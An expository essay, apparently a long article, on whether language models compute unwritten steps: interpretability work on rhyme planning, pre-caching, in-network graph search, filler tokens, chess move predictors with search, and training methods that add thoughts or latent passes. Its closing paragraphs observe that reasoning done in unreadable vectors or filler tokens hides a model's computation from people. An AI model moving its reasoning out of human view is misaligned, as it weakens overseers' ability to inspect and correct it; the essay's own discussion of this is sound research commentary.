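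To test whether this held for other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 of them. The model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases, usually as the natural end of a sensible sentence. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green." In the carrot poem, changing the same features at any position other than the line break had no effect on the final word.

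This is the kind of lookahead Maxwell imagined for his poem about cheeses, and it matches one way people write couplets, which is to pick the rhyme first. But a planner, as defined earlier, compares possible actions by their results. The tracing found two candidate words and a process for writing toward one of them. It did not find the model composing several possible lines and comparing their quality. The two active candidates could be the beginning of a search, or just the two words that best fit the sound and the subject.

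The model was also writing its own line, and Anthropic had trained it further after it learned to predict text. The experiment therefore can't show that predicting poems was enough to produce this behaviour, although the behaviour would help a model predict human poems.

The tracing method also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The method also doesn't explain the original model's attention patterns, which the second network takes as given. Their examples show that a particular process can happen in this model, but not how often it does.

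### Preparing for later tokens

The model might compute the features at the line break because they will help several words later, or because they already help predict the next word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first explanation pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is no use for the next token because later predictions will need it. They call the second breadcrumbs, in which the model computes something for the next token that also happens to be useful at later positions.

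A model reading a murder mystery might infer that the butler is lying because this helps it predict his next sentence. That inference would be a breadcrumb, since it would also help predict the ending. If the model compared the suspects' alibis while reading a description of the weather, it would be pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how a model learns. Let ℓᵢ be the loss at position i in a text of n tokens. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce

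ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

Myopic training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce ℓᵢ alone. Later positions can still use the results of that computation, but training does not reward it for being useful to them. If myopic training produces a higher loss than ordinary training, the difference measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

The first test used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x. It usually just has to repeat x, but occasionally it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but computing one at each position and adding them up later is easy. With ordinary training, the network computed the sine of every number as it arrived, even when only 1 position in 100 asked for a sum and about 90 percent of the sines were never used. Its error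 was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The results for ordinary language were different. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design. Its loss, in natural-log units, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so pre-caching lowered the loss by 0.12, or about 0.17 bits per token. A model that couldn't read anything from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Nearly all the benefit of earlier text therefore remained when training didn't reward preparation for later tokens, so at this size breadcrumbs account for most of what one position passes on to another.

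The gain from pre-caching grew with model size. In tests on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between the two kinds of training increased steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upward. The models had already had ordinary training, and the passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment had little chance of detecting preparation over long distances. The largest Pythia model is small by current standards, and the trend gives no precise figure for today's models.

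The rhyme features look like preparation, since the model won't write "rabbit" for several words. But they could also be breadcrumbs, because a poet who has chosen "rabbit" begins the line differently, so the choice may help to predict the next word. If a model still chose its rhymes early after myopic training, that would suggest the features are breadcrumbs.

Using filler is more clearly a form of preparation. When the next token is just another number in a count from 1 to 300, a model needs almost no computation to predict it and can work on the question instead. Wu and colleagues saw a small version of this in multiplication. Padding the numbers with extra zeros improved a model's accuracy after ordinary training but reduced it after myopic training.

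### Searching a graph

Finding a route through a graph can involve many more candidates than choosing a rhyme. The path-star experiments showed that training can fail to teach even an easy search. Saparov and colleagues, whose work Frydenlund cites, examined what a transformer does when it does learn to search. They trained small transformers to find the next step toward a goal in graphs of many shapes, with as many new examples as the models needed. The models learned to search when the mix of examples was suitable.

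The transformers learned to work on every point in the graph at once, whereas a person looking for a route on paper follows one line, comes to a dead end and goes back. For each point, they stored the set of points that could be reached from it, and each layer combined these sets into larger ones. If the distance covered doubles at every layer, six layers are enough for a route of 64 links, a saving like the one in the five-books task.

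This is search inside a forward pass, but it doesn't simulate a searcher who tries one route after another. The models had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. The method needs few layers in principle, so the difficulty seems to lie more in learning it than in fitting it into the network. A model that predicts text by someone who searched a large space may therefore use rules of thumb even where a parallel search would fit in the network.

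### Mathematics without written steps

School mathematics is a broader test because the problems require different kinds of hidden steps. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...*, collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The models had to answer with a number immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of the problems, and 51 percent when the prompt stated each problem five times.

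With five repeats, the model solved about half the problems that would take a good high-school competitor three to four minutes. In this range, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, which is quick to calculate for anyone who knows the method. The model failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. There are only eight, but finding them takes either several cases or a less familiar shortcut.

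The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates. Greenblatt asked it how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American contest. The model solved fewer problems as its estimates rose, so the estimates do track some kind of difficulty, but this may partly be difficulty for Opus 4.5 rather than for students. If the estimates are all twice as high as they should be, the three and a half minutes should be less than two.

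Memorized answers could also inflate the result. Greenblatt rejected several better-known collections because Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 percent of their problems right without written steps, regardless of difficulty. In the collection he used, the model succeeded less often on harder problems, but he couldn't rule out that it had seen some of the collection's problems or very similar ones.

He avoided this problem in a second test with 3,000 randomly generated expressions, each with five to seven operations. One was (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Five of its six operations must be done in sequence if the model works from the inside out. Opus 4.5 answered 46 percent of the expressions correctly, and 60 percent when the prompt stated each one ten times. It can't have memorized the answers to thousands of random expressions,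 so it must have done a good deal of calculation inside the network.

Greenblatt recorded only the answers, which don't show whether the model followed the order of operations or combined estimates and last digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59. The minutes a person would need to solve the problem don't show this either, because a person works through it one operation at a time, while a network can do many of those operations in parallel.

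## Predicting chess moves, where the deliberation is hidden

Yudkowsky's claim that prediction is not limited to human ability led to a dispute about chess. In a comment on his post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a reader called titotal imagined training a future language model on all chess games between humans, and none played by computers. To predict the moves of a champion such as Magnus Carlsen, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But titotal thought it would still learn only human chess, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it.

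Another reader, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training records listed the winner first, a user could start a new record by stating that White wins and let the model supply White's moves. Shlomi expected a good enough predictor to play superhuman chess this way. titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

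Bayes' rule shows how much difference naming the winner makes:

p(move | position, White wins) = p(move | position) × p(White wins | position, move) / p(White wins | position)

Naming White as the winner makes moves that lead to more White wins more probable, so the model predicts better if it can estimate where each move leads. But p(White wins | position, move) can't exceed 1, so if White wins half the games from some position, naming White as the winner can at most double the probability of any move. A brilliant move that one player in a thousand would find would still have a probability of at most two in a thousand. Naming the winner can raise probabilities more in bad positions, which White rarely goes on to win, but a perfect predictor would still mostly produce the ordinary moves of games that White happened to win, including games that Black lost by blundering.

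Training also does little to teach a model the difference. A game has three possible results, so knowing the result can reduce the total prediction loss on its moves by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is 0.02 bits per move over 80 moves. Shlomi is right that naming the winner changes the task, but the change is small for records of human games.

### Why game records make a clean test

Nearly every move in a game record appears without the reasoning behind it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess partly because programs already play better than any person, so a predictor need not be limited by weak play. Websites also record every position, move and thinking time, and they rate each player's strength. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best players. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess,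 a free site.

Chess also lets researchers compare how well a predictor does on the same moves with and without search. If it predicts people's moves better with search, the search has supplied something that the network alone did not.

The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the predictor's most probable move is the one the person played. Most of the studies below leave out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. No predictor can reach 100 percent, because equally strong players choose different moves in the same position.

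Memorized sequences explain only part of the accuracy. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used n-gram models, which predict a move from how often it has followed the same few moves in other games. Their accuracy fell around the fiftieth half-move (one turn by one player). In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, however, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found that neural networks predict moves better as a game goes on.

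### Adding search to a predictor

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, a family of nine networks that predict human chess moves. They used the design of AlphaZero but trained the networks on human games instead of self-play. Each network learned from 12 million games by players in one rating band, and the bands run from 1100 to 1900. The networks' best accuracies ranged from 50.8 percent for the one trained on the weakest players to 52.9 percent for the one trained on the strongest.

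Programs designed to win were much worse at predicting human moves. Stockfish matched 33 to 41 percent of them, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46 percent. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead makes it play worse, but not more like a weak human. The versions that searched deepest were generally the best predictors, even for players far below their level, which suggests that human mistakes are not simply the mistakes of a shallow search.

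Attempts to model a player's hidden calculation by adding search have had mixed results. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to the same networks and found that accuracy rose.

Both groups used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it picks the move a with the highest value of

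Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n_a + 1)

Q(a) is the average result so far of lines that begin with a, and P(a) is the probability that the human-trained network assigns to a. N is the number of lines explored so far from the position, and n_a is the number of those that began with a. The constant c determines how closely the search follows human habits. When the search ends, the predicted move is the one that began the most lines.

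Suppose people usually play move A, with P = 0.6, and its average result after 12 lines is 0.50. Move B has P = 0.1 and an average result of 0.60 after 3 lines. With c = 5, the scores are about 1.39 for A and 1.08 for B, so the search stays with the human favourite. With c = 0.5, the scores are about 0.59 and 0.65, so the search explores B.

Jacob and colleagues explored 50 lines per position and tried five values of c. They also tested a network trained on professional Go games.

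| Players | No search | Best value of c | Loosest search (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search made the predictions more accurate when it stayed close to human habits and less accurate otherwise. The gain for the weakest players is about twice the standard error and comes from the best of five settings, so it may be close to zero. The gain for players rated 1900 is clearer. Search also improved the probabilities of all the moves, not just the choice of the top one, reducing the average loss by 0.7 percent for players rated 1500, 1.5 percent for those rated 1900 and 2.1 percent for Go professionals.

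The constant c probably explains part of Maia's loss of accuracy in the earlier test. A search that relies too heavily on its own estimates finds moves that a person would miss or reject. But even the loosest setting in the table lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 points, less than the 5 to 10 that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported. They explored only 10 lines, which gives a coarse count, but they found that exploring more made no difference. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

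Jacob and colleagues also compared games played at different speeds. For players rated 1900, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 1.7 points in games with ten. It added 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. The figures for the slower games are uncertain because there were fewer of those games, but the trend is consistent with people calculating more when they have more time.

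### A record of thinking time

Chess websites record how long a player takes over each move, which is one trace of the hidden deliberation. Zhang and colleagues used these times to train Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. The training data contained 91 million fast games. Allie predicts both the next move and how many seconds the player will think, and its predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. A network that does the same amount of computation for every move can therefore predict fairly well which positions will make a person think for longer.

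Zhang and colleagues then gave Allie a tree search that explored more lines when Allie predicted that a person would think longer. On 884,049 positions, Allie matched 55.7 percent of moves without search and 55.9 percent with it. The gain appeared among players rated 2300 and above, so it barely shows in the average over all ratings. A search that explored 50 lines in every position predicted moves just as well, so adjusting the search to the expected thinking time did not improve the predictions.

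Search did help Allie play like a strong person. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search, 2318 with fixed search and 2528 with search that followed human thinking times. Without search, Allie fell short even though it adjusted to its opponent's rating. A version that assumed a rating of 2500 and always chose the most probable move still lost three quarters of its games against players rated above 2400. A predictor can match most of an expert's moves and still lose, because one missed calculation can decide a game.

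These results also bear on titotal's argument. Always choosing the most probable move can make a predictor stronger than the players it learned from, because it averages away their individual mistakes. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks seem to benefit from this. But the strongest Maia network played below the level of the players it learned from, except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate. Allie's records list the players' ratings before the moves and the result after them, so they don't test Shlomi's proposal to name the winner first.

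### The strongest players

A better network can add more accuracy than search does. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a family of predictors that treat each of the 64 squares as a token. The largest, with 79 million parameters, correctly predicted 57.1 percent of moves on Allie's test positions without search. Its advantage over earlier predictors was greatest for strong players, the group for whom search had helped Allie.

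In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested whether search still helps a Maia-3 network predict moves. Matilda takes the network's 16 most likely moves, has Stockfish score each one, and uses a small additional network to adjust their probabilities. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two versions on the same data with the same random seeds, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. He then repeated the comparison with scores from Leela.

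| Players' rating | Reduction in loss with Stockfish's scores | Reduction in loss with Leela's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2800 to 2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900 to 3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The scores reduced the loss most, by 41 percent, in positions where the Maia-3 network's top move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. This is good evidence that the players had calculated something the network alone had missed.

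An engine would also be good at predicting the moves of people who secretly use one. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as computer programs or flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts had supplied more than three quarters of the raw data above 3000. Some cheating may have gone undetected, but a similar experiment in Go suggests that cheating can't explain the whole effect. Search reduced the loss by 1.8 percent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, and by 2.2 percent for games from 2025. For strong amateurs, the effect was close to zero.

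Amateurs may still think ahead, despite the absence of a gain for them. Carlson cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players. A strong engine's score reflects what accurate calculation would find, so it doesn't help predict the different answer an amateur may reach after calculating for just as long. To predict that player, a model would need to search as the player does, including the mistakes. The search that Jacob and colleagues used comes closer because it judges positions with a network trained on the results of human games, but it doesn't reproduce any particular player's errors.

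### What a network works out without explicit search

Adding search may bring only a small gain because looking ahead helps little in predicting the move, or because the network already does enough of it within a forward pass. Researchers can't tell from accuracy figures which explanation is right, so they have also studied networks that choose moves without a search program.

Such networks can play very well. Monroe and colleagues describe work by Ruoss and others (2024), who trained transformers to reproduce a powerful search-based chess engine's evaluations of positions. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 94.2 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles in Monroe and colleagues' tests. It chooses a move by evaluating each legal one in a separate forward pass, so it effectively looks one move ahead. Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter network that Monroe and colleagues trained,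 solved 93.5 percent with one pass per position and did slightly better in games, with a rating of 2374 against 2299.

A high score on puzzles doesn't show whether a network compares possible continuations or recognizes patterns that usually make a move good. Monroe and colleagues cite Jenner and others (2024), who found evidence of learned planning inside a transformer from the Leela project. If that is right, at least one chess network does part of a search program's work in its own layers.

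Ruoss and others trained their network on evaluations from a search-based chess engine. Leela's networks learn from games the program plays against itself to predict which moves a tree search will favour and who will win. None of these networks was trained simply to predict human moves. In the games used to train Leela-CF, the search examined 600 positions for each move. The training data included the board and the outcome of that search, but none of the lines the search explored.

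Leela is therefore an unusually clear example of a network learning from a planner's conclusions alone. Planning is also easier to learn from Leela's training data than from human games, because the search behind the data follows a consistent procedure and plays far better than any person. The data records how much the search favoured each move, while a record of a human game gives only the move played. A person's move depends on mood, fatigue and taste as well as calculation. Evidence of planning in a Leela network shows that a network can learn to plan without seeing the planning steps, but not that human games provide enough signal for this.

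There is less evidence about the internal workings of networks trained on human games. Monroe and colleagues identified 8,192 features in Maia-3 and examined a sample, many of which correspond to standard tactics such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Recognizing a fork gives a network the result of a short calculation without making it compare moves. The features are consistent with predicting moves by rules of thumb, but the study did not test whether Maia-3 also represents later moves. Because Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as input, researchers could give it the same position with a low rating and a high one, and see whether any internal lookahead appears only when it predicts the stronger player's move.

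### From chess to prose

Even a general language model can learn to predict chess moves from text. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ordinary game records, and it matched 53.7 percent of the moves on Allie's test positions, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia networks. GPT-3.5 was far larger and may have seen many games in training. The result shows that predicting text can teach a model a lot about human decisions, but it doesn't show whether the model looks ahead when predicting a move.

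Learned habits alone predict most human chess moves about as well as habits and search together, and search helps most with strong players and slow games. The same pattern probably holds for prose, where hidden steps should matter more in an expert's carefully prepared argument than in a beginner's quick reply. The chess results also suggest that solving the writer's problem better than the writer did can make predictions worse, as happened when search strayed too far from human play.

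Earlier text can also reveal a plan that the writer never states. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, yet showing Maia each player's previous six moves raised its accuracy by about 3 points, more than any of the gains from search that Jacob and colleagues found. Earlier moves may reveal what a player is trying to do, or simply something about the player's style. Prose usually contains many more such clues, so a model has more ways to predict a writer's next step without working out the plan for itself.

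A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves at most, the rules determine what each one leads to, and the result shows who won. Writers have far more options, and their aims vary and often go unstated. A language model therefore can't learn to judge a sentence's consequences as directly as a chess network learns to judge a position. Researchers also have no equivalent of Stockfish to measure how much of the writer's planning the model has missed.

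A writer's identity is also likely to matter more for prediction than a chess player's. When Carlson gave Matilda the player's identity, the loss fell by only 0.4 percent on average for players rated above 2500. A chess position contains nearly everything relevant to the move, while a person's next sentence can depend on memories, private facts and earlier conversations that aren't in the text.

Writers can also revise, while each chess move is final and reflects only the thinking done before it. A novelist can finish the last chapter and then go back to plant a clue in the first. To predict that clue, a model may have to anticipate a decision that the novelist had already made but that appears hundreds of pages later.

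## What happens when the missing thoughts are written in

If ordinary text leaves out steps that would help predict it, adding them should make the text easier to predict, or at least easier to learn from. The simplest way to get these steps is to ask the authors for them. In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered $200,000 in prizes for stories annotated with their authors' thoughts. It set aside up to $1 million more for anyone who could produce such stories in bulk.

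### Paying authors for their thoughts

The Visible Thoughts Project asked for stories written as text adventure games, in which a dungeon master describes a scene, a player types an action, and the dungeon master continues the story. Before each scene, the author writes down what the dungeon master is thinking. In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout. In the notes, Morven, a Fire mage, has just discovered a zombie, and the player's roommate Lior knows who is shouting but not why. Lior then hopes aloud that Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. The notes make this remark easier to predict, because a model without them has to guess who is shouting and how much Lior knows.

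MIRI mainly wanted models that people could understand. If a model wrote thoughts like these before each scene, people could read them and change one to see whether the story changed with it. MIRI also thought the training might make a model's stories more coherent.

MIRI asked writers for about 250 words of thought for every 50 words of scene. It estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write a 1,000-step story, and that 100 such stories would take about 20 years of work and total 30 million words. In January 2022, MIRI published an unfinished story of 266 steps that met its standard. It replaced the large prizes with a rate of $10 per step in March 2023 and stopped recruiting writers that October. The announcement gives May 31, 2024 as the project's end date. MIRI's page for writers gives May 31, 2023, which must be a mistake, since the project was still recruiting months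 later. Neither page mentions a complete set of stories or a model trained on them.

### A thought before every token

Later projects had models write the thoughts, which is much faster. Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained a model to think after every token of ordinary web text. They knew of no earlier work that explicitly trained models to reason from text in general, as opposed to sets of problems. They started from Mistral 7B, a model that had already learned to predict text, and trained it further on mathematical web pages in three repeated steps:

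1. At each token, the model writes several short thoughts, using only the text up to that point.
2. It predicts what comes next with and without each thought, and a small added network decides how much weight the thought deserves.
3. Reinforcement learning makes a thought more likely if it led to better predictions than the other thoughts at the same place.

The reward for a thought is

log p(next few tokens | text, thought) − the average of this quantity over all thoughts tried there

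The score covers several tokens because a useful thought may be about the meaning of the text that follows rather than the exact next word. Like lookahead, such thoughts can help only an imperfect model, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge.

On average, the thoughts barely improved the model's predictions, and the improvement was concentrated on tokens that were hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem that applied or the start of the next step in a proof. In a passage about making magnesium nitride, the thought included the fact that the process starts with magnesium, which helped the model predict that the first step would be to heat magnesium. This was closer to retrieving a fact than to working something out. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thinking makes little or no difference to predicting most online text, and they found smaller benefits when they trained on general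 web pages. This is consistent with hidden reasoning affecting only a small share of tokens.

The model also did better on tests it had not trained for. Its score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Longer thoughts brought larger gains. Zelikman and colleagues compare these results with an earlier method that gives a model a meaningless "pause" token instead of a thought. When other researchers added pauses after a model's main training, its CommonsenseQA score rose only from 26.9 to 28.8 percent, and its GSM8K score fell. This comparison is rough because the starting scores differed, but it suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered.

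### Inferring the thoughts behind a page

Ruan and colleagues treated the writer's thinking as a hidden variable behind the text and trained a model on thoughts and text together. To generate the thoughts, they split mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each chunk and the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning behind the chunk.

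A coin flip decides whether the thought goes before or after each chunk. If it goes before, the model learns to think and then write, which means learning the joint probability p(thought, text). If it goes after, the model learns to infer the thought from the finished text, or p(thought | text). Special markers show where a thought begins and ends and which order applies, so one network can learn both tasks by ordinary next-token prediction.

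The network was TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each version trained on 8 billion tokens, but all except one had only 480 million tokens of original text. The rest of their training text was repetition or additions by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives scores on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent.

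| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion tokens of original text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

The model trained on inferred thoughts did better on these exams than the model trained on about 17 times as much original text.

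### How much came from the stronger model

GPT-4o-mini is much more capable than TinyLlama, so its thoughts may have helped mainly by passing on its skill. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so their results give a rough estimate of this effect. Compared with repeating the original text, plain paraphrases raised the MATH score by 5.3 points. Including reasoning steps in the paraphrases added 8.3 points, and presenting the reasoning as separate thoughts added another 6.0. Paraphrases with reasoning steps therefore achieved about 70 percent of the total improvement without any attempt to model hidden thoughts.

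Two more tests help explain the last 6 points. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks of text, the model still scored 22.4 percent on MATH. When they stopped the full model from using its thought markers during the exam, so it had to reason in ordinary text, it scored 20.3 percent. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 20.2 and 23.0 percent, well below the full model's 33.6. Much of the advantage seems to come from learning a separate mode for thinking and using it in the exam.

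Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve by writing its own thoughts. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts.
2. Have the trained model write four thoughts for each chunk of a new collection of 1.92 billion tokens.
3. Choose one of the four at random, with probability proportional to a weight w.
4. Train a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the collection with the chosen thoughts, then return to step 2 with the new model.

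The weight is

w = p(thought) × p(text | thought) / q(thought | text)

Here p(thought) is the probability of the thought before the model has seen the chunk, and q(thought | text) is its probability afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that one thought outlines a derivation and another copies the answer from the chunk, and that both have a q of 0.1. The outline has a p of 0.01 and gives the chunk a probability of 0.2. The copied answer gives the chunk a probability of 0.9, but its p is only 0.0001. The weights are 0.02 and 0.0009, so the model would choose the outline about 96 percent of the time. The formula therefore gives more weight to thoughts that someone could have had before writing the text than to thoughts that reveal what it says.

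MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for four when the researchers trained each model briefly on exam problems before testing it. The models also scored higher than others trained with the same amount of computation on the original text alone. Every round used the same collection and started from the same copy of TinyLlama, so the improvement between rounds must have come from better thoughts, none of which GPT-4o-mini wrote. Choosing from more candidates, up to eight, also improved the results.

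TinyLlama still learned what a thought should look like from the stronger model's thoughts on the first 240 million tokens, and Ruan and colleagues did not run the loop without them. The experiments therefore show that a small model can build on another model's thoughts, at least in mathematics, but not that it can begin without them. GSM8K scores also fell over successive rounds unless the models received the extra exam training, possibly because so much mathematical text had made them worse at everyday language.

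### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

In Ruan and colleagues' method, whoever writes the thought has already read the text that follows it. Reinforcement learning removes this advantage, because the model has to think before it sees what comes next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to competition problems and their solutions. The model writes a long chain of thought, then makes one guess at what comes next. A correct guess gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

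The starting model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason through problems. It was then trained only on tokens for which a smaller model's predictions were uncertain. The table shows how often the trained model predicted tokens correctly in new text. Even the "easy" group leaves out tokens that were nearly certain.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking, before training | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
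| Thinking, before training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Thinking, after training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Skill at solving problems did not carry over to predicting text, and thinking aloud made the model's guesses much worse until it had practised this task. After training, thinking improved accuracy by three to four percentage points, enough to match a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of this gain may come from practice on this kind of text rather than from thinking, since no model in the comparison trained on the same problems and then guessed without thinking.

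The extra thinking can also fail to help. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained by Dong and colleagues' method went back and forth between candidates for 1,376 tokens and wrongly settled on "same". A model trained by a newer method reached the correct word, "probability", in 165 tokens.

A reward for correct guesses also takes no account of how sure the model should be. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use the model's probabilities instead:

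reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p(next token | text)

A thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 receives a reward of 2 bits. The 0.1 comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the token without a thought. The reward is positive only if the prediction with the thought is better than the copy's prediction, whereas the reward in *Quiet-STaR* compares thoughts with one another.

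Thinking can make a prediction worse by settling a question too soon. Suppose a mystery has two equally likely suspects. A model that gives each a probability of 50 percent loses 1 bit on the name. Suppose it instead writes a thought that picks one suspect at random, then gives that suspect a probability of 98 percent. It loses 0.03 bits when the pick is right and 5.6 when it is wrong, an average of 2.8. Averaging the probabilities over many such thoughts would bring the loss back to 1 bit. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected score with a single thought can't exceed the score from averaging the probabilities over all possible thoughts.

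They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and tested it on mathematics and science exams. It averaged 36.0 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for a copy that continued ordinary training on the same text. Writing thoughts takes far more computation per token of text, so another comparison gave the ordinary model 35 times as much text. Even then, the ordinary model scored 38.0 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for the model trained to write thoughts. With compute matched, the method also scored higher than Dong and colleagues' method, 42.9 percent to 35.7 percent. The method worked only when the thoughts could be long enough, since a limit of 64 tokens per thought during training left the model at 11.5 percent, far below its starting score, while a limit of 2,048 tokens brought it to 42.2 percent.

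Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that these gains compound when the models then receive standard training in reasoning. All the scores rose, but the lead over ordinary training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6, and for a 12-billion-parameter model from 18.5 points to 2.8. The later training would apparently have taught the models much of what they learned by thinking about web text.

### Thoughts placed after the text

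A thought can also teach a model without helping it predict the text the thought is about. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to simulate an expert thinking through each document, then placed the result after it. Because a language model reads from left to right, these thoughts can't lower its loss on the document and can only change what it learns for later use.

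Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first was trained on original documents, and the second on about a third as many documents with thoughts added to them. The second model scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K and 21.8 percent on MATH, compared with 19.2 and 9.1 percent for the first. Its GSM8K score was slightly higher than that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 150 times as many tokens.

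The thoughts came from Qwen3-8B, which could already reason, and the study did not test another kind of text from the same model, as Ruan and colleagues had done with paraphrases. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a stronger model doesn't always write more useful thoughts. Thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave better results than thoughts from a 7-billion-parameter one on six of eight exams. Both models had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so the models trained on their thoughts may still have been learning from it indirectly.

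### Extra depth without words

These methods all add both words and computation, but *PonderLM-2* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds only computation. After a forward pass, its model feeds the final vector back in as input, rather than turning it into a token, and runs a second pass before predicting the next token. The model learned from 300 billion tokens of ordinary text with the usual loss, without help from a stronger model or a reward for reasoning.

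They compared it with standard models trained on the same text and with their group's earlier method, described in *PonderLM* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026). That method also repeats the forward pass but feeds back a blend of word vectors, each weighted by its word's predicted probability. The scores are averages over nine general tests.

| Model | Cost per token generated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
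| Standard, 1.4 billion parameters | 1 | 54.1% |
| Standard, 2.8 billion parameters | 2 | 57.3% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, blended words fed back | 4 | 56.5% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, final vector fed back | 2 | 58.5% |

The model that fed back its final vector also predicted ordinary text better than a standard model twice its size. With the same compute, running a small network twice worked better than running a larger one once. Using more than one unwritten step before each token improved the results further.

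So at least some of the benefit of thinking before a token doesn't depend on readable text. The extra pass increases serial depth, which pause tokens and filler don't do. This difference fits the weak results for pauses. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth, because later tokens can also attend to the extra vectors. It also doesn't show that words are unnecessary for long problems, where Hatamizadeh and colleagues' model needed thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens.

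This design makes a model's computation harder to read, because unreadable chains of computation can grow as long as the text, as they can in looped models that share stored vectors between rounds. To avoid processing the training text one token at a time, Zeng and colleagues approximated these chains by updating all the vectors in parallel for two or three rounds. MIRI had hoped to get a model's thinking written out as text, but this design improves predictions by doing more of the thinking in vectors that people can't read.

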